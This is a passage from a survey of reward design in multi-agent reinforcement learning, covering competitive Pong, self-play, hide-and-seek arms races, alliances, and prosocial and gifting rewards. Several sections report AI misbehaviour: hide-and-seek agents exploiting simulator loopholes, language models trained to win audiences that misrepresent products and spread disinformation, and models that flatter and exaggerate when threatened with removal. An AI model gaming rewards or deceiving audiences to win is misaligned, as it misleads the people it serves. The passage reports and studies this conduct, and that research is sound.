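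The researchers trained pairs of agents at nine values of ρ, each for 50 epochs of 250,000 steps, and rescaled the rewards so that the learning signal was equally strong at every value. Each trained pair then played ten games to 21 points. The researchers measured how long the rallies lasted, how many times the ball bounced off the top and bottom walls between hits, and how long the scorer took to serve again. They treat frequent wall bounces, which come from sharply angled shots, as a sign of aggressive play. An agent that never chooses to serve still serves after about 400 frames, because it occasionally acts at random.

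These averages come from the 2015 preprint of the study, which has the same title and is also by Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015):

| ρ | Hits per rally | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
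| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

At ρ = −1, the agents learned to park at the upper edge of the screen and pass the ball flat between them, in rallies that could go on indefinitely. The edge helped because a random move could knock a paddle off course in only one direction. Not every rally reached this pattern, so the averages for the two lowest values of ρ vary enormously between games. (The journal text puts the jump in rally length at ρ = 0.75, but its own figure caption and the preprint's averages show that it means −0.75.)

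When ρ was zero or higher, the agents played angled shots and tried to win the point. When it was zero or lower, they avoided serving, since a new rally could bring them nothing better than zero. Even the most cooperative pair avoided playing when it could, since that was the surest way not to lose the ball.

Two equally good players each average (ρ − 1)/2 per point. This is negative for every ρ below 1, so both would do better if the rally never ended. Yet the agents learned endless rallies only when ρ was −0.75 or −1. A simplified game helps explain why. Each player either keeps the ball in play or attacks, an attacker always beats a player who only returns the ball, and two attackers each win half the points. In the notation of the matrix games, the payoffs are R = 0, T = ρ, P = (ρ − 1)/2 and S = −1.

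For ρ between 0 and 1, these payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player would gain from a truce but gains more by breaking it. For ρ between −1 and 0, they form a Stag Hunt, because a player now loses reward by breaking the truce, even when the attempt succeeds. An agent should then keep the ball in play only if it expects its partner to do the same with probability above (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). This threshold is 0.6 at ρ = −0.25, one third at −0.5 and one seventh at −0.75, so cooperation becomes much easier to reach as ρ falls.

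Tampuu and colleagues think it matters that real agents also miss balls by accident. If a pair is not yet skilled enough to sustain a rally, one of them will soon miss anyway, and each agent may do best to compete for the smaller penalty. At ρ = −0.5, an agent that scores loses half a point and one that concedes loses a whole point. The agents therefore have a reason to compete before they are skilled enough to discover that they can both avoid a penalty by keeping the ball in play.

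### What a zero-sum reward removes and what it adds

At ρ = 1, an endless rally is worth 0 to each player, which is also the average value of an even match. As in any two-player zero-sum game, neither player ever has a reason to help the other.

Progress also becomes harder to measure, because the collective return, which is so informative in Cleanup and Harvest, stays the same however well or badly the two agents play. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a separate training objective for each side in *GameSmith*, a method for training language models on zero-sum games, because the average over both sides is always zero.

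A competitive game between two learners gives each an opponent that keeps improving. Tampuu and colleagues also trained an agent against Pong's built-in program, using the same zero-sum reward. This agent learned faster at first, because the program already knew how to play. But after 50 epochs, the agent trained against another learner beat it by an average score of 21–2. The agent trained against the program had learned to exploit a weakness in the program, which helped little against other opponents. It lost on average to all four versions of a simple hand-written player that follows the ball, while the agent trained against a learner beat three of them and lost narrowly to the fastest. Both agents had the same reward, so the advantage came from training against an opponent that could learn from its mistakes.

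*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in language models that played noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but its gains on reasoning tests levelled off once it had found strategies that beat that particular opponent. In self-play, where a model plays against itself, it kept winning only about half its games against slightly older versions, because they had improved too, but its reasoning kept improving. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, went from an average of 34.0% to 44.5% on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, without training on any mathematics problems.

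Imitation can contribute more to such gains than self-play does. In *GameSmith*, a language model wrote new zero-sum games, yielding 29 families of games for training. Imitating a larger model's play in these games raised the same small model's score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then added only 2.4 points.

The skills that agents learn this way can also help them cooperate, even though a competitive reward gives them no reason to cooperate with their rivals. In *MARSHAL* (2025), a model trained only on noughts and crosses also improved at a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The paper suggests that the model had learned to plan over several turns.

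### Arms races

When both sides keep learning, each new strategy creates a problem for the other side to solve. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, using simulated humanoid and four-legged agents in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000, but both wrestlers lost 1,000 in a draw, so sumo was not strictly zero-sum. An agent that cannot stand will never win by chance, so the researchers also rewarded basic movement at first and phased out those rewards early in training.

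In one contest, a blocker learned to raise its arms to stop a runner, and the runner learned to duck under them. One sumo wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Penalty kickers learned to feint left and right before shooting. None of these moves had its own reward. Wrestlers that received rewards for basic movement throughout training mostly learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and they lost to wrestlers trained mainly on winning.

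Competing against an opponent that is also learning does not always train an agent well. Bansal and colleagues found that when agents always faced the latest version of their opponent, one of them often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Including opponents from earlier in training gave better results. In humanoid sumo, an agent trained only against the latest version won 25% of its matches against agents trained in other ways, while one that faced versions from the second half of the training history won 63%. Pairs that trained together for very long also became specialized in beating each other and did worse against unfamiliar opponents. Training several policies in a pool made the humanoids more robust but made little difference to the four-legged bodies.

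The longest arms race in these studies comes from a game of hide-and-seek, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a space with walls, boxes and ramps. On each step, every hider received 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Nobody earned anything for touching a box or a ramp, yet the agents passed through six stages:

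1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before the seekers could move.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the shelter.
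6. The hiders locked every box before they built.

Baker and colleagues expected the race to end at the fourth stage. The fifth was possible only because the simulator let an agent propel itself while standing on a box it was holding. Agents found other loopholes too. A competitive reward reinforces any behaviour that wins, including moves the designer never meant to allow.

Hide-and-seek also combines competitive and shared rewards, and it shows that competition between groups can support cooperation within them. The teams compete, but teammates all receive the same reward, so they benefit from helping each other. Hiders often brought separate boxes to a building site. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

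The skills transferred only modestly. Agents that had first played hide-and-seek did slightly better than the comparison agents on three of five new tasks with the same objects. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned useful ways of representing their world but could not easily reuse their skills.

### Alliances and betrayal among three players

In a zero-sum game with three players, two can both gain if the third loses, so they may have a reason to cooperate. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) shows that this often creates a social dilemma between the potential allies.

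In the Matching game, three players each choose A or B. If all three choose the same move, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose the third player always chooses A. The other two can get 1/2 each if they both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone gets nothing. A player who chooses A gets 1/3 if its partner chooses A and 1/2 if its partner chooses B. The dilemma therefore involves fear of choosing B alone but not greed, since a player whose partner chooses B gets 1/2 either way. Because A is never worse than B, two learners both drift towards A unless they start out committed to the alliance.

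Such dilemmas are common in small games. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player zero-sum games with two moves each, and in 54% of them a player with a fixed strategy could put the other two in a social dilemma.

Another game, Gifting, adds the temptation to betray an ally. Each of three players starts with five chips. On its turn, a player must either give one of its chips to another player or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a payoff of 1, and players who tie share it. If everyone discards their chips, each player gets 1/3. If two players give each other chips instead, they get 1/2 each. But a player that accepts gifts and returns none can win the whole payoff.

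Self-interested learners stopped giving chips, and all three tied. They did not develop reciprocity on their own, but they could learn to give when another player already reciprocated. When the researchers replaced one player with a program that copied whatever the first player did, the first player learned to give chips because it always got some back.

Hughes and colleagues used contracts to help agents form alliances in a three-player game. Agents could propose an exchange of moves, and if two proposed the same deal, the game forced both to carry it out. Two agents with this ability reliably formed an alliance against a third that lacked it. When all three had it, they competed to be in the winning pair. In a weaker version, agents could break a contract but lost a point if they did. They still learned to form alliances, though they gave fewer chips.

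The total payoff in Gifting is fixed, so everything the allies gain comes from the player they exclude. Agents rewarded for outdoing one another may therefore still collude when there are more than two of them, especially if they can make enforceable promises.

### Competition, scarcity and aggression

Competition here refers to a feature of the reward, while scarcity is a feature of the environment and aggression is a feature of behaviour. The three often appear together, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of another.

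The self-interested agents in Gathering were aggressive because apples were scarce, although their reward contained no competitive term. In hide-and-seek, the reward was fully competitive, but the hiders built shelters. In Gifting, the same kind of reward led agents to throw away their own chips, which is wasteful but hurts nobody directly. Sumo wrestlers did attack each other, but the rules of sumo reward knocking the opponent down. Envy can also cause aggression, since inequity-averse agents may give up some of their own reward to punish a rival that is ahead.

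Making resources plentiful may not reduce aggression between agents with a strong enough competitive reward. Plentiful apples made the self-interested agents in Gathering peaceful, but competitive agents should still gain from reducing a rival's harvest. Suppose an attacker gives up 3 apples to stop its rival from eating 20, and apples are so plentiful that the attacker gains none from the rival's absence. A self-interested agent loses 3 points by attacking, while an agent with the reward r_i − k·r_j gains 20k − 3, which is positive for any k above 0.15. At k = 1, the agent gains 17 points despite eating fewer apples. This is a prediction, because Leibo and colleagues trained only self-interested agents in Gathering.

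### Language models rewarded for beating rivals

When language models compete for an audience, the likely harm is deception rather than physical attack. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 simulated people each chose the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message. A second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

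These are the results for text feedback. The second column shows the trained model's win rate against its original version, in percentage points above 50%. The last two columns show how often a separate model, GPT-4o, flagged the messages for misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
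| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The best-known figure from the study, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the Qwen result for social media. It is a large relative increase from a low starting point, and most of the messages remained free of detected disinformation. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. Still, across both training methods and all the kinds of harm that El and Zou measured, harmful content usually increased, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. (The abstract pairs some gains in performance with increases in harm from a different model or training method, so its figures do not show how much harm came with a given gain.)

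One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the reported figure was at least 78. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it could not check such details against the source. The gains in persuasion carried over to real people, at least in sales, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

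It is less clear that competition caused the deception. Both training methods favoured whichever message the audience liked better, and a seller with no rival could also learn to exaggerate if it earned more by doing so. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of competing with a rival from the effect of pleasing an audience that cannot check the facts. The harm also falls mainly on the audience, whose welfare is not part of the reward, so a reward that made the two sellers care about each other would not fix it.

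*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) comes closer to isolating rivalry, though it changed the models' instructions instead of training them. Four leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, discussed the same questions with and without a warning that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. A judge model scored their contributions for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about their own work and attacks on others. The warning raised the combined score from 0.25 to 1.15 on open-ended research questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays, where a measure of factual accuracy also fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Because the warning combined competition with a threat of removal, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

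The effect was much smaller on questions with a definite answer, where the score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. Ma and colleagues suggest that a debate can converge on a correct answer, whereas an open question leaves more room for self-promotion. Adding an impartial judge that commented on the quality of each proposal reduced the competitive behaviour on every task and made the open-ended answers more factual. But on the questions with definite answers, accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.10 with the judge, perhaps because its comments discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires.

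## Shared and prosocial rewards

Teammates in hide-and-seek all received the same reward, so they had a reason to help each other. A shared reward removes the conflict of interest within a group. In Clean Up, the orchard died without a shared reward and was productive with one. But sharing makes learning harder, because each agent's reward depends mostly on what other agents do. A prosocial reward is a compromise that counts other agents' results but gives more weight to the agent's own.

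### What a shared reward hides

Suppose several agents are each rewarded with the total number of apples the group picks, and one of them tries a new route that brings in one extra apple per episode. This raises the total by 1, but the total also varies with the other agents' luck and exploration. If the harvests of n agents vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of the total is n times that of a single harvest, so the agent needs about n times as many episodes to detect that the new route is better. Rewarding agents with the average instead of the total does not help, because it divides both the extra apple and the noise by n.

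Agents that see only part of the world face a further difficulty, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call spurious reward. An agent may be rewarded for something a teammate did out of its sight, and learning then reinforces whatever the agent was doing at the time. Both difficulties get worse in larger teams, where most rewards have nothing to do with what a given agent did.

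When agents share a reward, some stop contributing altogether, which is known as the lazy agent problem. Sunehag and colleagues illustrate it with a football team of two players who share a reward for goals. One player happens to become the better scorer. Although both players get the same reward, the weaker one learns not to shoot, because the team usually does worse when it shoots than when it leaves the ball to its teammate. It then never gets the practice it needs to improve.

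Sunehag and colleagues let the agents learn how to divide the credit for a shared reward. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own actions from what it has observed. During training, the system adds these estimates and adjusts the networks so that the sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent then acts on its own estimate. In a game called Fetch, where two agents carry objects back to a drop-off point, one agent's estimate rose sharply just before it delivered an object, although the reward went to the whole team.

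The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones on seven two-player tasks. In one, each agent learned separately from the team's reward, and in the other, a single learner controlled both agents. Dividing up the credit worked much better than either, but it did not always prevent laziness. In the hardest version of Fetch, where the agents had to pass through a single corridor, one agent could still go idle unless both used the same network. Sharing a network kept either agent from falling behind in skill, but it caused problems in another game, in which one player earned ten times as much per apple as the other. The method also requires the designer to train all the agents together, which is impossible when some belong to someone else.

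### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

A designer can also start with mostly individual rewards and share more of them as the agents improve. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. In the game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes on OpenAI Five's team.

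Each hero first earned a raw reward, ρ_i. Some events, such as winning the game or destroying a tower, paid every hero on the team. Others, such as collecting gold or dying, affected only the hero concerned. A setting called team spirit, τ, then mixed each hero's raw reward with the team's average:

r_i = (1 − τ)·ρ_i + τ·(average of ρ over the team)

At τ = 0, each hero keeps its own reward, although all five still have a common interest in winning. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. At τ = 0.3, a hero's own reward has a weight of 0.76, because it is also part of the average, and each teammate's reward has a weight of 0.06. At τ = 1, all five rewards have a weight of 0.2, so every hero receives the same amount.

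Berner and colleagues wanted the final agents to care only about the team's success, but they found that a lower team spirit made the learning signal less noisy at the start, when the heroes were still learning to fight. They also tested several fixed values in early training, measuring skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program scores about 105, and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. Up to a score of about 125, agents learned fastest with a team spirit of 0. By 150, a value of 0.5 was best. The researchers expected 1.0 to be best later, but the experiment was too short to test this. They also tried drawing a random team spirit for each game, hoping the agents would explore more selfless and more selfish play, but soon dropped the idea.

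OpenAI Five shared rewards only among teammates. The system subtracted the average reward of the five opponents from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes added up to zero. An agent with a team spirit of 1 is therefore rewarded as much for its teammates' successes as for its own, but still competes fully with the opposing team. OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

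### One prosocial partner in a Stag Hunt

OpenAI controlled every hero on its team, but Peysakhovich and Lerer consider a designer who controls only one agent and may care only about that agent's points. They show that this designer can still benefit from rewarding the agent for its partner's points as well, provided that the game is a Stag Hunt.

A generalized Stag Hunt is any two-player game with R > T ≥ P > S, where R is each player's reward when both hunt, T is the reward for foraging while the partner hunts, P is the reward when both forage, and S is the reward for hunting alone. For example, R could be 2, T and P could both be 1, and S could be −2 because the stag gores a lone hunter.

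An agent should hunt if it is confident enough that its partner will hunt too. With a prosocial weight of a, the confidence it needs is:

p* = [(P − S) − a(T − S)] / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

With these payoffs, p* = (3 − 3a)/4. A self-interested agent (a = 0) therefore needs to be 75% sure that its partner will cooperate, but an agent that weights both agents' payoffs equally (a = 0.5) needs to be only 37.5% sure. The threshold is lower partly because the prosocial agent gives less weight to being gored itself, and partly because its reward also drops when it leaves its partner to be gored.

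The basins of attraction change accordingly. A pair is certain to end up hunting only if both agents start above their thresholds, and certain to end up foraging only if both start below. Otherwise the result depends on how fast each one learns. This table assumes that the two starting beliefs are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%:

| Pair | Certain to hunt | Certain to forage | Depends on learning |
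|---|---|---|---|
| Both self-interested | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One prosocial (a = 0.5) | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both prosocial (a = 0.5) | 39% | 14% | 47% |

A single prosocial agent halves the region in which foraging is certain. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any generalized Stag Hunt, the basin of joint hunting grows as either agent becomes more prosocial. They also prove that at some level of prosociality, no higher than 1, one prosocial agent is enough to make joint hunting the only attractor. At that level, the prosocial agent prefers to hunt regardless of what it expects its partner to do. The partner sees this, becomes confident that the agent will hunt, and starts hunting out of self-interest, because R is greater than T. Both agents then earn R, so the prosocial agent earns more points than it would have by foraging.

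The level this requires is (P − S)/(T − S). In the example it is 1, so the agent would have to ignore its own points entirely. Equal weights are not enough, because they make the agent maximize the total, and hunting alone lowers the total from 2 to −1. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the level is only one third. Hunting alone there raises the total from 2 to 3, because the partner gains more from foraging alone than the hunter loses.

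When Peysakhovich and Lerer trained agents on the matrix game, making one agent in a pair prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. Neither arrangement guaranteed that the pair would hunt, and the result depended on how much a lone hunter lost.

### Larger groups

With more than two agents, the effect of a prosocial agent depends on who plays whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose a single action to play against all its neighbours and received the average payoff. In a star network, where four agents were connected only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial was often enough to get the whole group to hunt. When all five were connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little influence.

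This follows from the payoffs above, under which an agent does better by hunting only if at least three quarters of its neighbours hunt. An outer agent in the star has one neighbour, the central agent, so it does better by hunting if the central agent reliably hunts. In the fully connected group, each agent has four neighbours and needs at least three of them to hunt, so one reliable hunter is not enough.

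Coordination is harder still in the weak-link game, where five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and lose 1 point per unit. Everyone then receives A times the lowest effort in the group. All five do best when everyone chooses maximum effort, but any common level of effort is an equilibrium, because a player who works harder than the rest gains nothing. Even with five prosocial agents and a large A, the groups coordinated poorly.

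Caring about the others does not solve this problem, because effort above the group's minimum does not help them either. Suppose A = 2 and the other four players each choose the higher of two neighbouring effort levels with probability x. A self-interested player should choose the higher level only if the probability that all four others do so, x⁴, is at least one half, so x must be at least 84%. For a player that gives equal weight to its own reward and the average reward of all five, x must be at least 74%. This threshold is lower, but still high for agents that start out choosing at random.

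### Stag Hunts that take many steps

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents on longer games, three of which were played on a 5×5 grid. They compared pairs of self-interested agents, pairs of prosocial agents (a = 0.5), and pairs with one of each.

- In Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 point. The stag is worth 5 points to each agent if both step on it at once, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. The stag moves towards whichever agent is closer.
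- In Harvest (a different game from the orchard of the same name), a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Waiting is best for both, but only if neither agent picks the plants early.
- In Escalation, both agents earn a point each time they step together onto a marked square, and then the next square lights up. If one agent breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak's length.
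- Escalation Pong applies the same idea to the video game. Each hit earns both players a point, but when one player misses the ball, the other pays a penalty proportional to the number of hits so far.

Pairs of prosocial agents generally coordinated better than self-interested pairs, and higher penalties made coordination harder. In the two Escalation games, the benefits of prosociality varied smoothly with the risk, because agents could learn to cooperate for slightly longer at a time. Prosociality had the weakest effect in Markov Stag Hunt, and in Harvest when the risk was extremely high.

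A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but hardly at all in Markov Stag Hunt. Even when a reward favors cooperation, agents have to come across cooperation before they can learn it. In Harvest, agents that move at random often pick mature plants by accident, so they discover early that waiting is rewarded. In Markov Stag Hunt, the agent the stag is chasing is the one most likely to run into it, usually while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. In another version, where the stag ran from the agents, they never learned to hunt it because they almost never landed on it together by chance.

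Prosociality has drawbacks as well. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent if the game is really a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the agent does better by being selfish if its partner cannot adapt. Adding a partner's reward also makes an agent's own reward noisier, which slows learning in games where the agent has little effect on its partner.

### Social value orientation

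All these agents have a fixed weight on other agents' points. Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, describes the same kind of preference as an angle. In McKee and colleagues' version, the angle compares the average reward of the other agents with an agent's own. If the others get nothing, the angle is 0°. If they get as much as the agent does on average, it is 45°, and if they get everything, it is 90°. Each agent has a target angle, θ*, and loses reward in proportion to its distance from that target:

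U_i = r_i − w·|θ* − θ|

Here θ is the angle the agent observes, and w sets the weight of the social term. An agent with a target of 0° is individualistic, one with 45° is prosocial, and one with 90° is altruistic.

Unlike the prosocial reward, the angle depends only on how the agents divide the reward, not on the total, so it is 45° whether everyone has 2 apples or 200. A 45° agent also loses reward when the others do better than it does. McKee and colleagues compare their 45° agents to earlier work on inequity aversion. An altruist's social term is highest when the agent gets nothing and the others get something, although the agent still receives its ordinary reward for every apple it eats.

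The researchers tested whether a population with mixed preferences would do better than a uniform one. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time for each 1,000-step episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies once agents have eaten all its apples. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of the three angles, and 80 mixed ones. The mixed populations had average angles from 15° to 75°, with standard deviations between about 6° and 11°.

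The table shows the average collective return, with equality in brackets. Equality ranges from 0, if one agent earned everything, to 1, if all agents earned the same.

| Population | Average angle | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 (0.90) | 0 (0.34) |
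| Mixed | 30° | 659 (0.94) | 2 (0.40) |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Among the uniform populations, only the altruists did well in Cleanup. The 45° agents did barely better than selfish ones, perhaps because equal returns could satisfy their social term even if those returns were very low. The altruists' returns were also very uneven, since most of them worked while a few ate. McKee and colleagues therefore compared median returns, which stay low if only a few agents do well. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones.

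They argue that agents in mixed populations learned more general policies. In a population of identical altruists, an agent can settle into one role regardless of who else is playing. An agent in a mixed population keeps meeting partners who are more or less willing to clean than it is, so it has to learn how to clean, how to harvest, and when to switch.

The behaviour of two successful mixed populations fits this account. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and went there while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch. All the agents learned to harvest and to cooperate to some extent, though on average they behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

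It is unclear how much of the improvement came from diversity. The best mixed populations averaged 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. Altruists at 90° may do worse simply because 90° is too extreme. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing raised the collective return only from 666 to 764 in HarvestPatch and from 1 to 6 in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with slightly higher medians in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but had no significant effect in Cleanup. The median is also an indirect measure of generality, since the researchers did not test the agents with partners from outside their own population.

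### Agents that reward each other

Designers can let self-interested agents give reward to each other instead of building concern for others into each agent's reward. Lupu and Precup proposed this in 2020 with a method called gifting, which adds an action for transferring reward to another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two of the variants. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses as much reward as the recipient gains. In the budget variant, each agent has a fixed amount of reward to give away in each episode.

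A self-interested agent has no reason to give anything away in a game played once. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that zero-sum gifts disappear at every pure-strategy equilibrium and that gifting adds no new pure-strategy equilibria. Gifting can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because they try out gifts while learning. Wang and colleagues argue that in a stag hunt, a gift can compensate a partner for the risk of hunting alone.

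They tested this in three Stag Hunts, where hunting together was worth 2 and foraging 1. The table gives the share of 1,024 training runs that ended in joint hunting, with gifts of 10 points:

| Payoff for hunting alone | Confidence needed to hunt | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 92% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped most where hunting was riskiest and did slightly more harm than good in the safest game, which has the same payoffs as the worked example above. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder, which outweighs the benefit when the risk is low. Even with gifting, about four runs in five ended in foraging. Larger groups gained less. With four agents, the share that hunted rose only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

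Gifting is hard to learn partly because its benefits arrive late. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. If the second agent gave the first agent 2 points for pulling the lever, both would gain. But the first agent changes its behaviour only after many rounds of learning, usually over several episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode, so the gift looks like a pure loss to the second agent.

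Yang and colleagues gave each agent a second network, an incentive function, which decides how much to reward the others for what they do. It learns in a cycle:

1. The agents play an episode and receive both the game's rewards and each other's incentives.
2. Each agent updates its policy using everything it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the game in that new episode, minus the cost of the incentives it paid.

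These agents reliably found the best solution in Escape Room and came close to the best division of labour in Cleanup. Yang and colleagues also prove that two such agents reach mutual cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But an agent must know or estimate how the others learn to predict the effect of its incentives. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) also points out that the incentives are not subtracted from the giver's reward. The penalty for giving them affects only how the incentive function learns.

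### How much self-interest agents can keep

Agents could instead agree in advance to exchange a fixed share of their rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how small this share can be while still making cooperation each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest proportion of their own rewards that agents can keep under this condition.

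With two players, exchanging a share of the rewards has the same effect on incentives as a prosocial weight of the same size, so the thresholds from the matrix games still apply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, agents can keep just under 75% of their rewards. In the Stag Hunt with the same four numbers, they can keep only two thirds. Cooperation is already an equilibrium there for self-interested agents, but the exchange must also remove the fear of cooperating alone. Unlike a prosocial reward, the exchange transfers real points between agents, so self-interested agents have a reason to sign such a contract. The contract must be binding, because an agent would gain by collecting its share of the others' rewards and keeping all of its own.

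In larger groups, players may have to give up much more of their rewards. Suppose each of n players has a dollar to keep or to put into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally. Contributing is the best choice only if players keep less than 2/n of their rewards, which is half in a group of four and a tenth in a group of twenty. In the group of twenty, the other 90% is spread over nineteen players, so each player still values a dollar of its own about twice as much as a dollar for any one of the others. Willis and colleagues show that the effect of group size depends on how the players influence each other, and that in some games a well-chosen pattern of who shares rewards with whom keeps the amount players must give up from growing with the group.

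For games that take many steps, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate the same quantity by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents on individual rewards, which produced selfish policies, and then gradually reduced the share of its own reward that each agent kept until the group's return stopped improving. With seven agents, the self-interest level was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. If rewards were shared equally, each agent would keep one seventh, or about 0.14. At the lower end of these ranges, an agent values its own apple about 2.5 times as much as another agent's in Commons Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up.

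In Commons Harvest, the average collective return jumped from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. In Clean Up it rose more gradually, from 3,646 at 33% to a peak of 4,613 at 25%. When the researchers trained new groups from policies that had learned the game alone, agents at the self-interest level did better in both games than agents with a fully shared reward. The researchers suggest that a larger individual stake helps an agent learn from its own actions and makes it less likely to become lazy. The new groups also learned to cooperate, though more slowly, when agents kept slightly more than the estimated self-interest level. Agents that have already learned to be selfish therefore seem to need a larger change in their rewards than those that haven't.

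Sharing rewards does not help in every game that looks like a dilemma. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's return in this game. Eating green mushrooms is already in an agent's own interest, because it makes more of them grow and the agent is rewarded when others eat them later. Agents did not learn this when they started in a full group, but they did when the researchers began with one player and added the others gradually.

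Sharing rewards does not solve the coordination problem either. Even with fully shared rewards, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected fewer apples than a single agent did alone on the same map. All seven would have earned more if one of them had followed that agent's policy while the other six stood idle in an empty corner.

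## Inequity-averse rewards

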